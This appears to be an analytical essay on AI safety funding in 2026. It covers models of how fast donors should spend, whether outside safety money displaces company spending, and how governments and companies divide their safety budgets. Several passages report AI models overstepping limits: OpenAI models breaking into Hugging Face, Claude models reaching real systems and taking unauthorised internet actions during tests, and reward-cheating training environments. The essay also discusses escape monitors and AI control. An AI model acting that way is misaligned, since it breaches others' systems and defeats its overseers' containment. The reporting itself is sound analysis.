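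The Anthropic pledges have since had the opposite effect. Even if only a fifth of the employee money goes to AI safety, that fifth will be worth nearly four times the model's starting capital. The estimates of past work are also far too low. Cook and Corlouer estimated all spending on AI risk research and influence up to 2022 at $365 million, and Coefficient Giving committed almost that much in August 2026 alone.

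The dates also need to be converted into years remaining. The table's first two columns use median arrival dates of 2030 and 2040, which were eight and eighteen years away when the paper was written. Someone who now accepts Ord's median of 2038, twelve years away, falls between them. But a rate for today can't be read straight from those columns, because the amounts of money and existing research have changed so much.

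### Research that other people pay for

Cook and Corlouer say their model's biggest weakness is its treatment of research by people outside the community. The main version includes only research that the funder pays for. They reason that a small amount of outside research makes little difference, and that if there is a lot, "our own spending schedule does not matter". This is a serious limitation because companies and governments may soon pay for most safety research.

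The S-shaped curve makes the effect of outside research harder to predict than the 1/total rule does. An extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success, Q, in proportion to Q × (1 − Q). If outside research lifts the chance from 10% to 50%, an extra unit from the funder becomes almost three times as valuable. If outside research lifts it from 10% to 99%, the unit becomes about a ninth as valuable. Cook and Corlouer presumably have the second case in mind, where other people will solve the problem anyway.

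A funder who expects that others may solve the problem can still have a reason to spend sooner. Cook and Corlouer suggest approximating this case with a higher discount rate, as if each year carried a risk that someone else's solution would make the funder's work redundant. A higher discount rate raises the best rate of spending now. Money saved for the problem is likely to arrive too late to be useful, although the funder can then spend it on something else.

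In the earlier scenario where company safety spending doubles every year, total spending rises from $2.25 billion in 2026 to $8.25 billion in 2030 if foundations spend a constant $1.85 billion a year. If all of it funds the same pool of research and yearly output is x^0.3, where x is that year's total spending, a dollar spent in 2026 produces 2.5 times as much as one spent in 2030, or 1.8 times as much if the later dollar is first invested at 8.5% a year. Growing company budgets therefore favour early giving, even though they reduce how much the gift adds to the chance of success. This result depends on company research being a substitute for the research donors fund.

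### Dickens's slower schedule

Michael Dickens built a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year. The funder in the model starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if the research falls short. Otherwise, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things, and each doubling of that money adds the same amount of good.

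If the median date for AGI is about 2050, Dickens's funder should spend at most about 3% of its capital a year. If the median is a decade away, the funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

Two assumptions explain much of the difference from Cook and Corlouer. First, Dickens gives value to leftover money. In an earlier draft of his model, which did not, the best strategy was to spend a much larger share, in some cases everything at once. Valuing leftover money suits a donor who also cares about global health, but not a fund that can only spend on AI safety. Second, he assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale. This removes the advantage of spending in a lean year, because a billion dollars spent at once produces as much research as a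 billion spread over ten years. Dickens acknowledged that this is unrealistic, and correcting it would make early spending look better.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the gap between 5% and 35% suggests. Cook's simulation favoured 4–6%, and Dickens thought it more likely than not that donors concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly. Neither model estimates how much sooner a funder should spend if it expects governments or companies to spend more later.

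### Reasons to wait

Waiting lets money earn a return. If yearly spending of x produces output of x^0.3, and spending grows by a fraction g each year, giving now beats waiting a year when (1 + g)^0.7 is larger than the donor's gain from waiting, expressed as a multiplier. At Cook and Corlouer's long-run return of 8.5%, the multiplier is 1.085, and spending has to grow by more than 12% a year. Ord's penalty for nearsightedness implies that a year's delay could also make the work up to 10% more useful, because people would understand the problem better. At 10%, spending has to grow by more than 29%. The foundations' commitments grew by about 260% from 2025 to 2026, so ordinary returns were a poor reason to wait in 2025. They would be a better reason if funding levelled off.

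Some investments have done much better than 8.5%. Anthropic's listing price valued the company at five times the figure Kaufman used, though each share gained less because the company issued new ones. A fivefold gain would cancel the whole advantage of giving before a tenfold rise in funding. An employee who kept her shares through 2026 may therefore be able to do more for AI safety than if she had managed to sell and donate them in 2025. She could not have known this in advance, and most donors could not buy the shares.

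A funder may also want a reserve for when everyone can see that AGI is close, which Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm". In their model, being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months makes success 36% more likely than it would be without a fire alarm. To their surprise, it also raises the best rate of spending before the alarm. These figures deserve little weight because the model gives spending a different exponent after the alarm, so how productive the last months look depends on whether money is counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Their main results leave the alarm out.

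The collapse of FTX shows how spending sooner can go wrong if the expected money never comes. A donor who expected Bankman-Fried's fortune to greatly increase funding for the field, and gave all her savings in early 2022 to act before it did, had nothing left to give when groups lost their funding. Dickens argues that the fraud was unusual but that the failure of a young, fast-growing company was quite predictable. Anthropic now has a public share price and has raised over $80 billion, which makes a sudden collapse less likely, but the expected gifts again depend on how one company does.

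How much this risk matters depends on what happens if the money doesn't come. Suppose yearly spending is equally likely to rise tenfold or stay the same. With yearly output of x^0.3, a dollar kept for later is worth 0.6 of a dollar given now, so giving now is better even at Dickens's 50% odds. If the alternative to the tenfold rise is instead that spending halves, a dollar kept for later is worth 0.91 of a dollar given now, and a single year's return of 8.5% would almost make up the difference.

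A donor can protect against a collapse without keeping the money herself. If she gives a charity enough for three years, it can hire before the windfall and still pay its staff if the windfall never arrives. She loses the chance to move the money to a better group later, and the charity's reserve will probably earn less than her investments would have.

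## Whether outside safety spending adds to company spending or replaces it

The models of when to give mostly assume that a donor's dollar adds a dollar of safety work. It adds less if an AI company would otherwise have paid for the same work, and more if the company responds by doing more itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done, so some overlap is likely.

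### Why companies may cut back when outsiders spend more

The 2026 essay on equilibrium analysis, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to expect outside safety spending to displace a lot of company spending. The first is commercial. A company spends on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making models more capable. If an outside group supplies some safety work for free, the company's next safety dollar earns less, so the company moves money to capabilities until the two returns are equal again. The essay therefore concludes that commercially useful safety work has roughly zero value, whether it is done inside or outside a company.

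The essay has no equations, but a simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Take a company with a research budget of M that values safety work S and capability work K according to

a × ln(S) + (1 − a) × ln(K)

Suppose a company divides a research budget of M between safety and capabilities, and always spends a fixed share, a, on safety. Without outside help, it spends a × M on safety. If an outside group gives it safety work worth g that is identical to its own, the company in effect has M + g to divide, and it wants a × (M + g) of safety work in total. The gift therefore adds only a × g of safety work. For a company that spends 1% of its research budget on safety, as in the scenarios to 2030, a $1 million gift adds $10,000 of safety work and frees $990,000 for capabilities.

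Displacement is nearly complete only if the outside work is exactly what the company would have bought. The company has to know about the work, trust it and adapt it to its own models. If only half of a grant produces such work, and the company would never have paid for the other half, displacement falls to about half of the grant.

The essay also notes some exceptions. People who care about catastrophic risk may do a safety job better than whoever the company would have hired instead, for example by refusing to train a model in a way that only hides a problem. Some companies may pay for safety work that does not serve their commercial interests. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to human extinction, so according to the essay, displacement has probably not misled funders much so far. It is a bigger concern for grants made from now on.

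### How fewer incidents could lead to less safety work

The essay's second reason is that people respond to incidents. An incident alarms companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. When that effort prevents further incidents, people relax and the effort falls again. The essay compares this cycle to a thermostat. On this account, work funded by a donor can lose its effect even if no company would have paid for it, because the work prevents incidents that would have made companies and governments act.

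The size of this effect depends on how strongly companies respond. Suppose each extra $1 million a year of safety work prevents one minor incident a year, and each incident leads companies to spend $4 million a year more. A donor now adds $1 million a year. Incidents become rarer, companies cut back, and some of the incidents return. The process settles when companies spend $800,000 a year less than before, so total safety effort has risen by only $200,000. In general,

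share of the gift that companies offset = km / (1 + km)

where k is the extra company spending that each incident causes and m is the number of incidents that each dollar of safety work prevents. In the example km is 4, so companies offset 80%. If each incident led to only $250,000 of extra spending, km would be 0.25 and they would offset 20%. Nobody has measured k or m for AI safety.

In this thermostat model, companies respond to visible trouble, which can be a poor guide to danger. An AI system that has learned to appear well behaved causes few incidents, so companies may do little about it. The author accepts this and doesn't claim that the resulting level of safety is adequate.

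The author divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI systems cannot take over the world even if nobody contains them. In the second, they could take over unless companies contain them. In the third, containment no longer works, and people are safe only if the systems have the right aims. The author thinks that preventing incidents in the first stage may be slightly harmful, because people would survive those incidents and might respond with a treaty that prevents a later takeover.

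### Work that companies would not replace

Both arguments favour work that companies have little reason to buy and that doesn't make incidents rarer.

| Kind of work | Effect on visible incidents | The essay's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training current models to avoid harmful actions | Fewer incidents | Expect little impact, since companies will do it anyway |
| AI control (containing and monitoring models that may be misaligned) | Fewer incidents | Research it now, perhaps in secret, and use it from the second stage |
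| Tests for misalignment | Can expose problems publicly, or help companies fix them early | Mostly useful from the second stage |
| Ambitious alignment research for far more capable systems | Little | Still worth funding |
| Research on how to verify a treaty | Little | Fund it |
| Advocacy for policies against extinction risk | Little, but it helps turn incidents into policy | Fund it |

The advice on control is hard to follow because companies need practice before they can reliably contain a dangerous system, and nobody will announce when the second stage starts. The author admits not knowing when companies should begin or when that stage will start.

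Advocacy by safety groups may also lead companies to lobby more. The author replies that lobbying at least costs the companies money, that the public distrusts them, and that groups with a plan ready could have a lot of influence after a large incident. The opposition is already well funded. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political group that opposes regulations it thinks would unduly delay AI and is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million.

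Little of this shows how industry donors respond to safety advocates. Guardrails Alliance, a group on the advocates' side, formed to counter Leading the Future, so there the advocates were responding to industry money. The Brockmans also reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million. Funders of advocacy should expect opposition, but they have no good reason to assume that opponents will spend an extra dollar for each dollar they give.

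### What companies do with the money they save

If a donor gives $1 million to a research group and a company responds by spending $800,000 less on the same work, total spending on that work rises by only $200,000, and the company has $800,000 left over. The company might put that money into its next safety project, so that total safety spending still rises by the full $1 million. It might pay the money to shareholders, which would make the gift poor value but harmless. Or it might spend the money on capabilities and bring dangerous systems closer.

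A rough calculation suggests the harm in this last case is small. If the leading companies spend $40 billion a year on research, $800,000 is 0.002% of a year's research. If progress is proportional to spending, that money brings later systems forward by about ten minutes. Companies and foundations together spend about $2.25 billion a year on safety in the earlier scenario, so losing ten minutes of preparation means losing about $45,000 of safety work. The gift still adds a net $155,000 of safety work.

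| Share of a $1 million gift that companies offset | Safety work added | Safety work lost because AI arrives sooner | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $28,000 | +$472,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $45,000 | +$155,000 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $53,000 | −$3,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $56,000 | −$46,000 |

On these assumptions, a gift does harm only if companies offset at least about 95% of it. The company in the simple model offsets 99%, so even a gift that funds a perfect substitute for the company's own work would do only slight harm. The essay also describes this harm as minor. But the table values lost time only by the safety research lost. If governments need the time to agree on rules, ten minutes is worth more than $45,000.

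A published method can free up money at several companies. If five companies would each have spent $800,000 developing it, a donor who funds it saves them $4 million in total. The companies lose little safety by dropping this work, since they would have duplicated one another's efforts. But if all $4 million goes into capabilities, the resulting loss of time is equivalent to losing about $225,000 of safety work, which is more than the $200,000 that the gift added.

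### Evidence from charitable giving

Economists have studied displacement for decades, mostly by asking whether public money replaces private money. In 1983 Peter Warr showed that a government can sometimes give to a charity without raising the charity's total income. Suppose two people give a charity $600 and $400, and care only about its total income and the money they have left for themselves. The government taxes each of them $100 and gives the charity $200. If each then gives $100 less, both have as much left as before, and the charity still receives $1,000.

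Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalized the result in 1986 and showed when it fails. If the government taxes people to fund a charity, someone who gave nothing cannot give less, and someone who gave $50 cannot fully offset a $100 tax. In both cases the charity's total rises.

James Andreoni argued that people also enjoy the act of giving, which he called "warm glow", so they don't treat a government's gift as a perfect replacement for their own. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, he had players divide tokens between themselves and a shared fund, and for some groups he built a compulsory contribution into the game. If those players had cared only about their final payoffs, they would have cut their voluntary contributions by the full compulsory amount, but they cut them by about 71% of that amount.

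Like Warr's donors, an AI company benefits from safety work whoever pays for it. But a foundation doesn't tax the company to fund its gift, so the gift leaves the company better off, and the company may spend a little of the gain on safety. The limit that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found matters more here, which is that a company that spends nothing on a problem has nothing to cut. Outside work on that problem therefore adds its full value unless the company was about to start working on it.

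Companies also have something like Andreoni's warm glow, because customers and regulators give them much more credit for their own safety work than for an outside paper. Laws that require a company to assess its own models have a similar effect, because a nonprofit's research on a different model doesn't meet the requirement. Both are reasons to expect outside spending to replace only part of company spending, but the 71% figure comes from players in a laboratory and isn't an estimate for companies.

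### Evidence from publicly funded research

Research spending is a closer comparison because companies do the spending. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 studies in 2000, 11 of which reported that public research money replaced private research money. Nine of the 19 studies of firms or smaller units reported replacement, compared with 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. David, Hall and Toole considered the overall evidence ambivalent.

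Two problems make studies like these hard to interpret. Governments tend to fund promising fields, where companies would have raised their spending anyway, and the increase can look like crowding in. Public money can also drive up scientists' pay, so that companies spend more without doing more research. The second problem could easily arise in AI safety, where a foundation that hires experienced researchers may force companies to raise salaries, which would increase their safety budgets without adding anyone to their safety teams.

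*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025) dealt with the first problem by using predicted changes in defence research spending. Defence budgets often change for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. The study compared government-funded research with later privately funded research, using data on industries across OECD countries and on individual firms in France. When government-funded research rose by 10%, private research rose by 5 to 6%. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, gives a lower figure of 4.3% for defence research.

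These percentages could mean fairly little money in AI safety, because companies may spend less on it than outsiders do. Foundations expect to commit about $1.85 billion in 2026, so a 10% rise would be $185 million. If companies spend $400 million, a rise of 5 to 6% would be $20 million to $24 million, or 11 to 13 cents for each extra outside dollar. If companies spend $2 billion, they would add 54 to 65 cents for each extra outside dollar. Either way, outside spending would increase company spending (crowding in), the opposite of what the equilibrium argument predicts.

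There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over, though. Governments often pay firms to do defence research, which leaves the firms with laboratories and trained staff they can use for their own projects. A grant to an independent safety group gives an AI company neither. But Moretti and colleagues also found that government-funded research in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries. This is a better parallel to published safety work, since the firms abroad benefited from research their own government had not funded.

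The other difficulty is that the study counted all private research, whatever its purpose. An AI company might respond to an outside discovery about how models work by doing more research on capabilities and less on safety. Its total research would rise, as in the study, even though the outside money had displaced some of its safety spending. The evidence from defence makes it look less likely in general that outside funding completely displaces private research, but it can't show that outside safety funding leads companies to spend more on safety.

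### What companies did after the incidents of 2026

The incidents of mid-2026 partly test the thermostat argument, because they show how companies respond when alarm rises. OpenAI's response was large. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

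OpenAI also began to monitor its riskiest work more closely. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost on to customers. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of computing costs about $200 million, which is half the yearly safety spending assumed for all the leading companies combined in the scenarios to 2030.

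By November the changes had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting the company's training systems off from the internet, monitoring models in most of the settings where people use them, and requiring a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases, and no safety budget would include that delay.

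Some of the response is harder to count as safety spending. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against hackers, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports. The help includes AI tools, training and technical support. It may well protect hospitals and power companies, but it doesn't make OpenAI's models safer, and it could bring in future customers.

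Anthropic's largest known staff shift came before the July incidents. In early April its security team began a company-wide push, because its new models had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its staff were using far more AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. At $1 million per person per year, three months of 150 engineers' time would cost about $37 million.

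This push fits the commercial argument well, since a company has obvious reasons to protect its models from theft. It fits the thermostat argument less well, because Anthropic acted on dangers it foresaw rather than on a public incident. In April, Anthropic also froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it uses to train its models. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only after they were repaired.

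OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack raised safety effort at Anthropic. It led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, and Anthropic found three in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, and asked outside testers to follow new rules on isolation and supervision.

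Both companies put most of this new effort into containment, monitoring and security. Donors who fund the same things are now more likely to replace company spending than they were in early 2026. But companies can overlook work that is clearly in their own interest. Anthropic admits that its spring push missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran, and that is where its July incidents happened. A donor who had paid someone to check those test environments in May would not have replaced anything Anthropic was doing.

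Outside testing also led to some of the new company effort. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test, and this was one of the incidents Anthropic was responding to. Publicly funded testing had exposed a problem that the company then spent its own money on. The example is mixed because the test also gave the model the opportunity to take those actions.

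OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It is hard for a company to replace such independent assessment with work by its own staff. Goodfire's researchers will help to debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If donors paid for that work, their money would be much more likely to replace OpenAI's own spending.

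OpenAI also faced pressures other than incidents. It had promised independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and California sued it in the week of the announcement. The accord and the lawsuit were themselves partly responses to incidents, so they broadly fit the thermostat argument. But because of them, we can't tell how much OpenAI would have done for commercial reasons alone.

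None of this shows what companies do when alarm falls. The thermostat argument holds only if they cut back after a quiet period, and they may not. Once a company has built a monitor and made it a condition of release, someone has to decide to remove it, and that decision could look very bad after the next incident. Safety effort might therefore rise after each incident and stay up. In that case, outside work that makes incidents rarer won't lead companies to cut existing safeguards, but it could still delay the next increase.

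### Late responses and harm that nobody can undo

A donor can still do a lot of good by bringing forward work that a company would eventually have done. The essay accepts that companies and governments respond late and unevenly. In its view, the target level of safety effort (the thermostat's setting) rises as AI becomes more capable, and OpenAI's effort had fallen below that level before July. The risk that outside spending displaces company spending is therefore least worrying where companies are slowest to respond.

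The response also depends on people outside the company finding out about incidents. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that the July attack came to light partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its role. If the essay is right, work on incident reporting or independent audits is more valuable because it would bring the response sooner.

Some failures leave nobody able to respond. The essay applies its second argument only up to the point where AI systems could take over the world. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that in politics, people resist preparing for disasters but rush to act after them, so campaigners should use their influence on early action only where waiting for the first shock would be too late. A donor can apply the same test to research by asking whether the first clear warning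 would leave enough time to do the work.

Incidents do harm even when people survive them. A break-in costs the victims money and may expose their data, and a worse one could shut down a hospital. Someone who lets incidents happen in the hope of better policy accepts that harm without knowing how governments will respond. Governments may react to hacking by paying for cyber defence while doing little about misaligned AI. The essay's view that more warnings would be welcome makes sense only if the warnings are mild and lead to the right policies.

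### When outside work makes safety cheaper

Measuring displacement in dollars can also be misleading. A company might use a monitor that adds 20% to computing costs on a quarter of its work, which raises its total computing bill by 5%. If outside researchers reduce the monitor's added cost to 5%, the company can monitor all its work for the same money. The research hasn't displaced any spending, and the company monitors four times as much. If the company had already been monitoring half its work, extending the cheaper monitor to everything would halve its monitoring budget. Measured in dollars, that is displacement, even though the company now monitors twice as much of its work.

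Outside safety work can also encourage a company to take more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* argues that this added risk can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety work, or even outweigh it. For instance, a company might hold back a model because it sees a 5% chance of disaster if it releases it. Outside researchers then publish a method that lowers the chance to 1%, and the company decides to release the model. The method works, but the risk from that model has risen from zero to 1%.

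The result is different if a competitor was going to release a similar model anyway. Suppose the competitor's model also carries a 5% risk and the published method lowers it to 1%. Even if the first company now releases its own model, the two together carry a risk of about 2%, compared with 5% without the method. Safety research that companies can use is therefore most likely to increase risk when it removes the only obstacle to releasing a system that nobody else is ready to release.

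## Which safety problems companies and governments will pay for

Growth in safety budgets lowers the value of present work only on the problems that the new money reaches. Suppose expected total funding for AI safety rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, but the share expected to go to alignment research falls from 20% to 4%. Expected funding for alignment research then rises from $200 million to $400 million, so by the 1/total rule, an extra dollar of it loses half its value. A donor who looked only at the overall total would have predicted a 90% loss.

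Companies and governments will probably fund the safety work that serves their own interests. A company gains most from safety work that keeps its products usable, protects its reputation and keeps it out of court. A minister can most easily defend spending on threats that voters and security officials already recognise, such as cyberattacks and epidemics. Both have less reason to fund work on problems that will appear only in far more capable systems, or work that might restrict their own actions.

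### The British package by purpose

The British package of October 2026 is a good test because the government said what each sum was for. The table groups the items in techUK's list by purpose and adds the £40 million unit for incidents with rogue agents, which Professional Security reported.

| Purpose | Amount | Share | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165m | 22% | A laboratory, surveillance and medical countermeasures |
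| Cyber defence | £130m | 18% | AI tools that find weaknesses and defend networks |
| AISI | £120m | 16% | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Rogue agents | £40m | 5% | Investigating and responding to incidents |
| Industry support | £158m | 21% | £80m for buying research from British firms, £60m for investing in them, £18m for a chip design academy |
| Adoption and growth | £128m | 17% | £60m AI Pathfinder Fund, £30m for regional mayors, £23m for research on AI's economic effects, £15m prize |

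The full package totals £741 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, published four days before the Budget, gives about £600 million, mainly because it includes no Pathfinder Fund, no unit for rogue agents and £20 million less for procurement. Nearly two fifths of the full package supports British industry and the use of AI, so the $800 million in the headline greatly overstates the funding for AI safety.

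Biosecurity and cyber defence get 65% of the £455 million for security, and AISI gets 26%. No item is specifically for alignment research. If AISI spent a quarter of its additional money on alignment, that would be £30 million, or 7% of the security total. The unit for rogue agents deals with AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, but only after something has gone wrong.

HM Treasury justifies the package partly on national security grounds, but also argues that it will give investors confidence and help businesses adopt AI. This makes safety spending easier for industry to support, and techUK counts the money for AISI, procurement and chip design among its own successful requests. Binding rules are harder to get than funding. Earlier that month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protections. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala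 Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointing out that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Companies favour some of the same problems. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving their credits to the biosecurity initiative. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that no company can sufficiently reduce such dangers alone. OpenAI had already committed $1 billion to cyber defence in September. A donor who funds work on either problem should therefore expect new money from both governments and companies, and more dilution than in most of AI safety.

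### From "safety" to "security"

Both governments had moved towards security before the incidents of 2026. Britain's testing body was still called the AI Safety Institute in November 2024, when the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* announced £8.22 million for a separate laboratory to study AI and national security. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* reports that the first grant fund under the new name offered £5 million for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems.

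In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to check foreign AI systems for hidden flaws, and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. A year later, an executive order directed the government to test the most advanced models for cyber capabilities before release. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that developers will give agencies up to 30 days of early access for these tests.

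The same review of grants shows that governments can require work without paying for enough of it. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law, has to police standards on manipulative AI systems, but it lacked the capacity to test for manipulation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $700,000 to two nonprofits that were developing tests for the office before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It gave another $63,000 to a group whose format for recording test results CAISI has adopted. A law that gives a regulator a new duty may therefore raise the value of a small donation for a year or two, until the regulator's budget covers the work.

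### Governments do fund alignment research

AISI has remained interested in alignment since its name changed. In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described its job as understanding the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce the risks. The next month AISI launched the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for outside researchers, with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

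This is a counterexample to the claim that governments pay only for protection from cyberattacks and pathogens. The American programme for university research on interpretability and control is another. Ministers can also describe basic research as security work. In DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, linked alignment to protecting national security. Seven months later, Narayan justified the same fund by saying that people won't use AI unless they trust it. These incentives rule out little safety research, because almost any of it can be presented as good for security or growth.

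The fund also shows companies paying for research with no immediate use in their products. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, says the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. That contribution is less than 1% of what OpenAI committed to cyber defence seven months later.

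The amounts weaken this counterargument. The fund is about a sixth the size of the new money for biosecurity, and the British government supplied only part of it, alongside companies, foundations and public bodies in Canada and Australia. So governments do fund alignment research, but it has so far been a small part of their safety spending. Later budgets will probably somewhat dilute the value of an alignment project that would appeal to AISI's reviewers, but less than they dilute the value of an equally good biosecurity project.

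### What companies do and leave out

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies' safety practices on 37 indicators in six areas. The three companies that did best received these grades.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | B+ | B− | B− |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
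| Safety frameworks (written plans for dangerous capabilities) | B− | C+ | C |
| Harm from current systems | B− | C | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

Existential safety covers a company's plan for controlling far more capable systems, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. The other six companies failed in this area. The ranking fits the incentives fairly well, since customers and regulators can see a published framework or a harmful answer much more easily than they can judge a plan for controlling systems that don't exist yet.

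The grades don't measure spending, though. The panel graded against absolute standards, and nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so a company could spend heavily and still get a D. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic increased their monitoring in response to the July incidents. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. But that indicator counts towards the information sharing grade, so it can't explain the low grades for existential safety.

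The index and the Founders Pledge review give more direct evidence that legal requirements influence companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European law approached. They did what the law would soon require but kept much of their discretion. The panel found that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

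Reputation seems to have mattered in the other case. In research that Google didn't pay for, the research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse violence when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google paid to build its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which went on to fund FAR.AI's further work, so it isn't neutral, but the sequence is plausible.

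### The OpenAI Foundation

A nonprofit doesn't need a commercial return on its grants, so the OpenAI Foundation could pay for problems that OpenAI itself neglects. According to Manifund, the foundation has three main programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and support for civil society. It is developing a fourth on AI's economic effects. The resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people.

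Half of that list matches the two largest security items in the British package. The foundation appointed a head of biological resilience in July 2026, but in November it was still advertising for a model safety programme officer. Its spending on model safety could still grow, because it has hired Michael Belinsky, who used to run the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences.

Nobody outside the foundation can check how it divides the money, because it hasn't published its list of resilience grants. Manifund cites an Inside Philanthropy report that gives combined totals for all the programmes. By late September the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion within a year counts approved agreements, so it could meet the goal while having paid out much less. Safety researchers also have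 no way to apply, which makes it harder for people with unusual projects to reach the foundation.

### Whether promised money arrives

The best-known promise of company resources for long-term safety failed. In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The same month Fortune reported, citing about six people who knew the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

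The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing has tripled every year since, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.7% of the total three years later. Anyone who uses a pledge to forecast safety spending should first check whether the percentage applies to a fixed amount or a growing one.

In 2026, OpenAI accepted 20% in extra computing costs for monitoring, a safety measure that addresses an immediate danger to its business. Two years earlier, it had reportedly refused computing for research on future systems. The two decisions aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI was much richer by 2026 and had far more computing, but the difference is what you would expect from the incentives.

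Other promises have had mixed results.

| Promise | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, October 2023: more than $10m in safety grants | Most of it distributed in 2024 and 2025, no new recipients in 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels | Weaker or void by June 2026 |
| OpenAI, February 2026: £5.6m for the Alignment Project | Part of a fund that has awarded its first 60 grants |
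| Mercor (a company that supplies experts to AI developers), September 2026: $5m for safety research | Open for applications |
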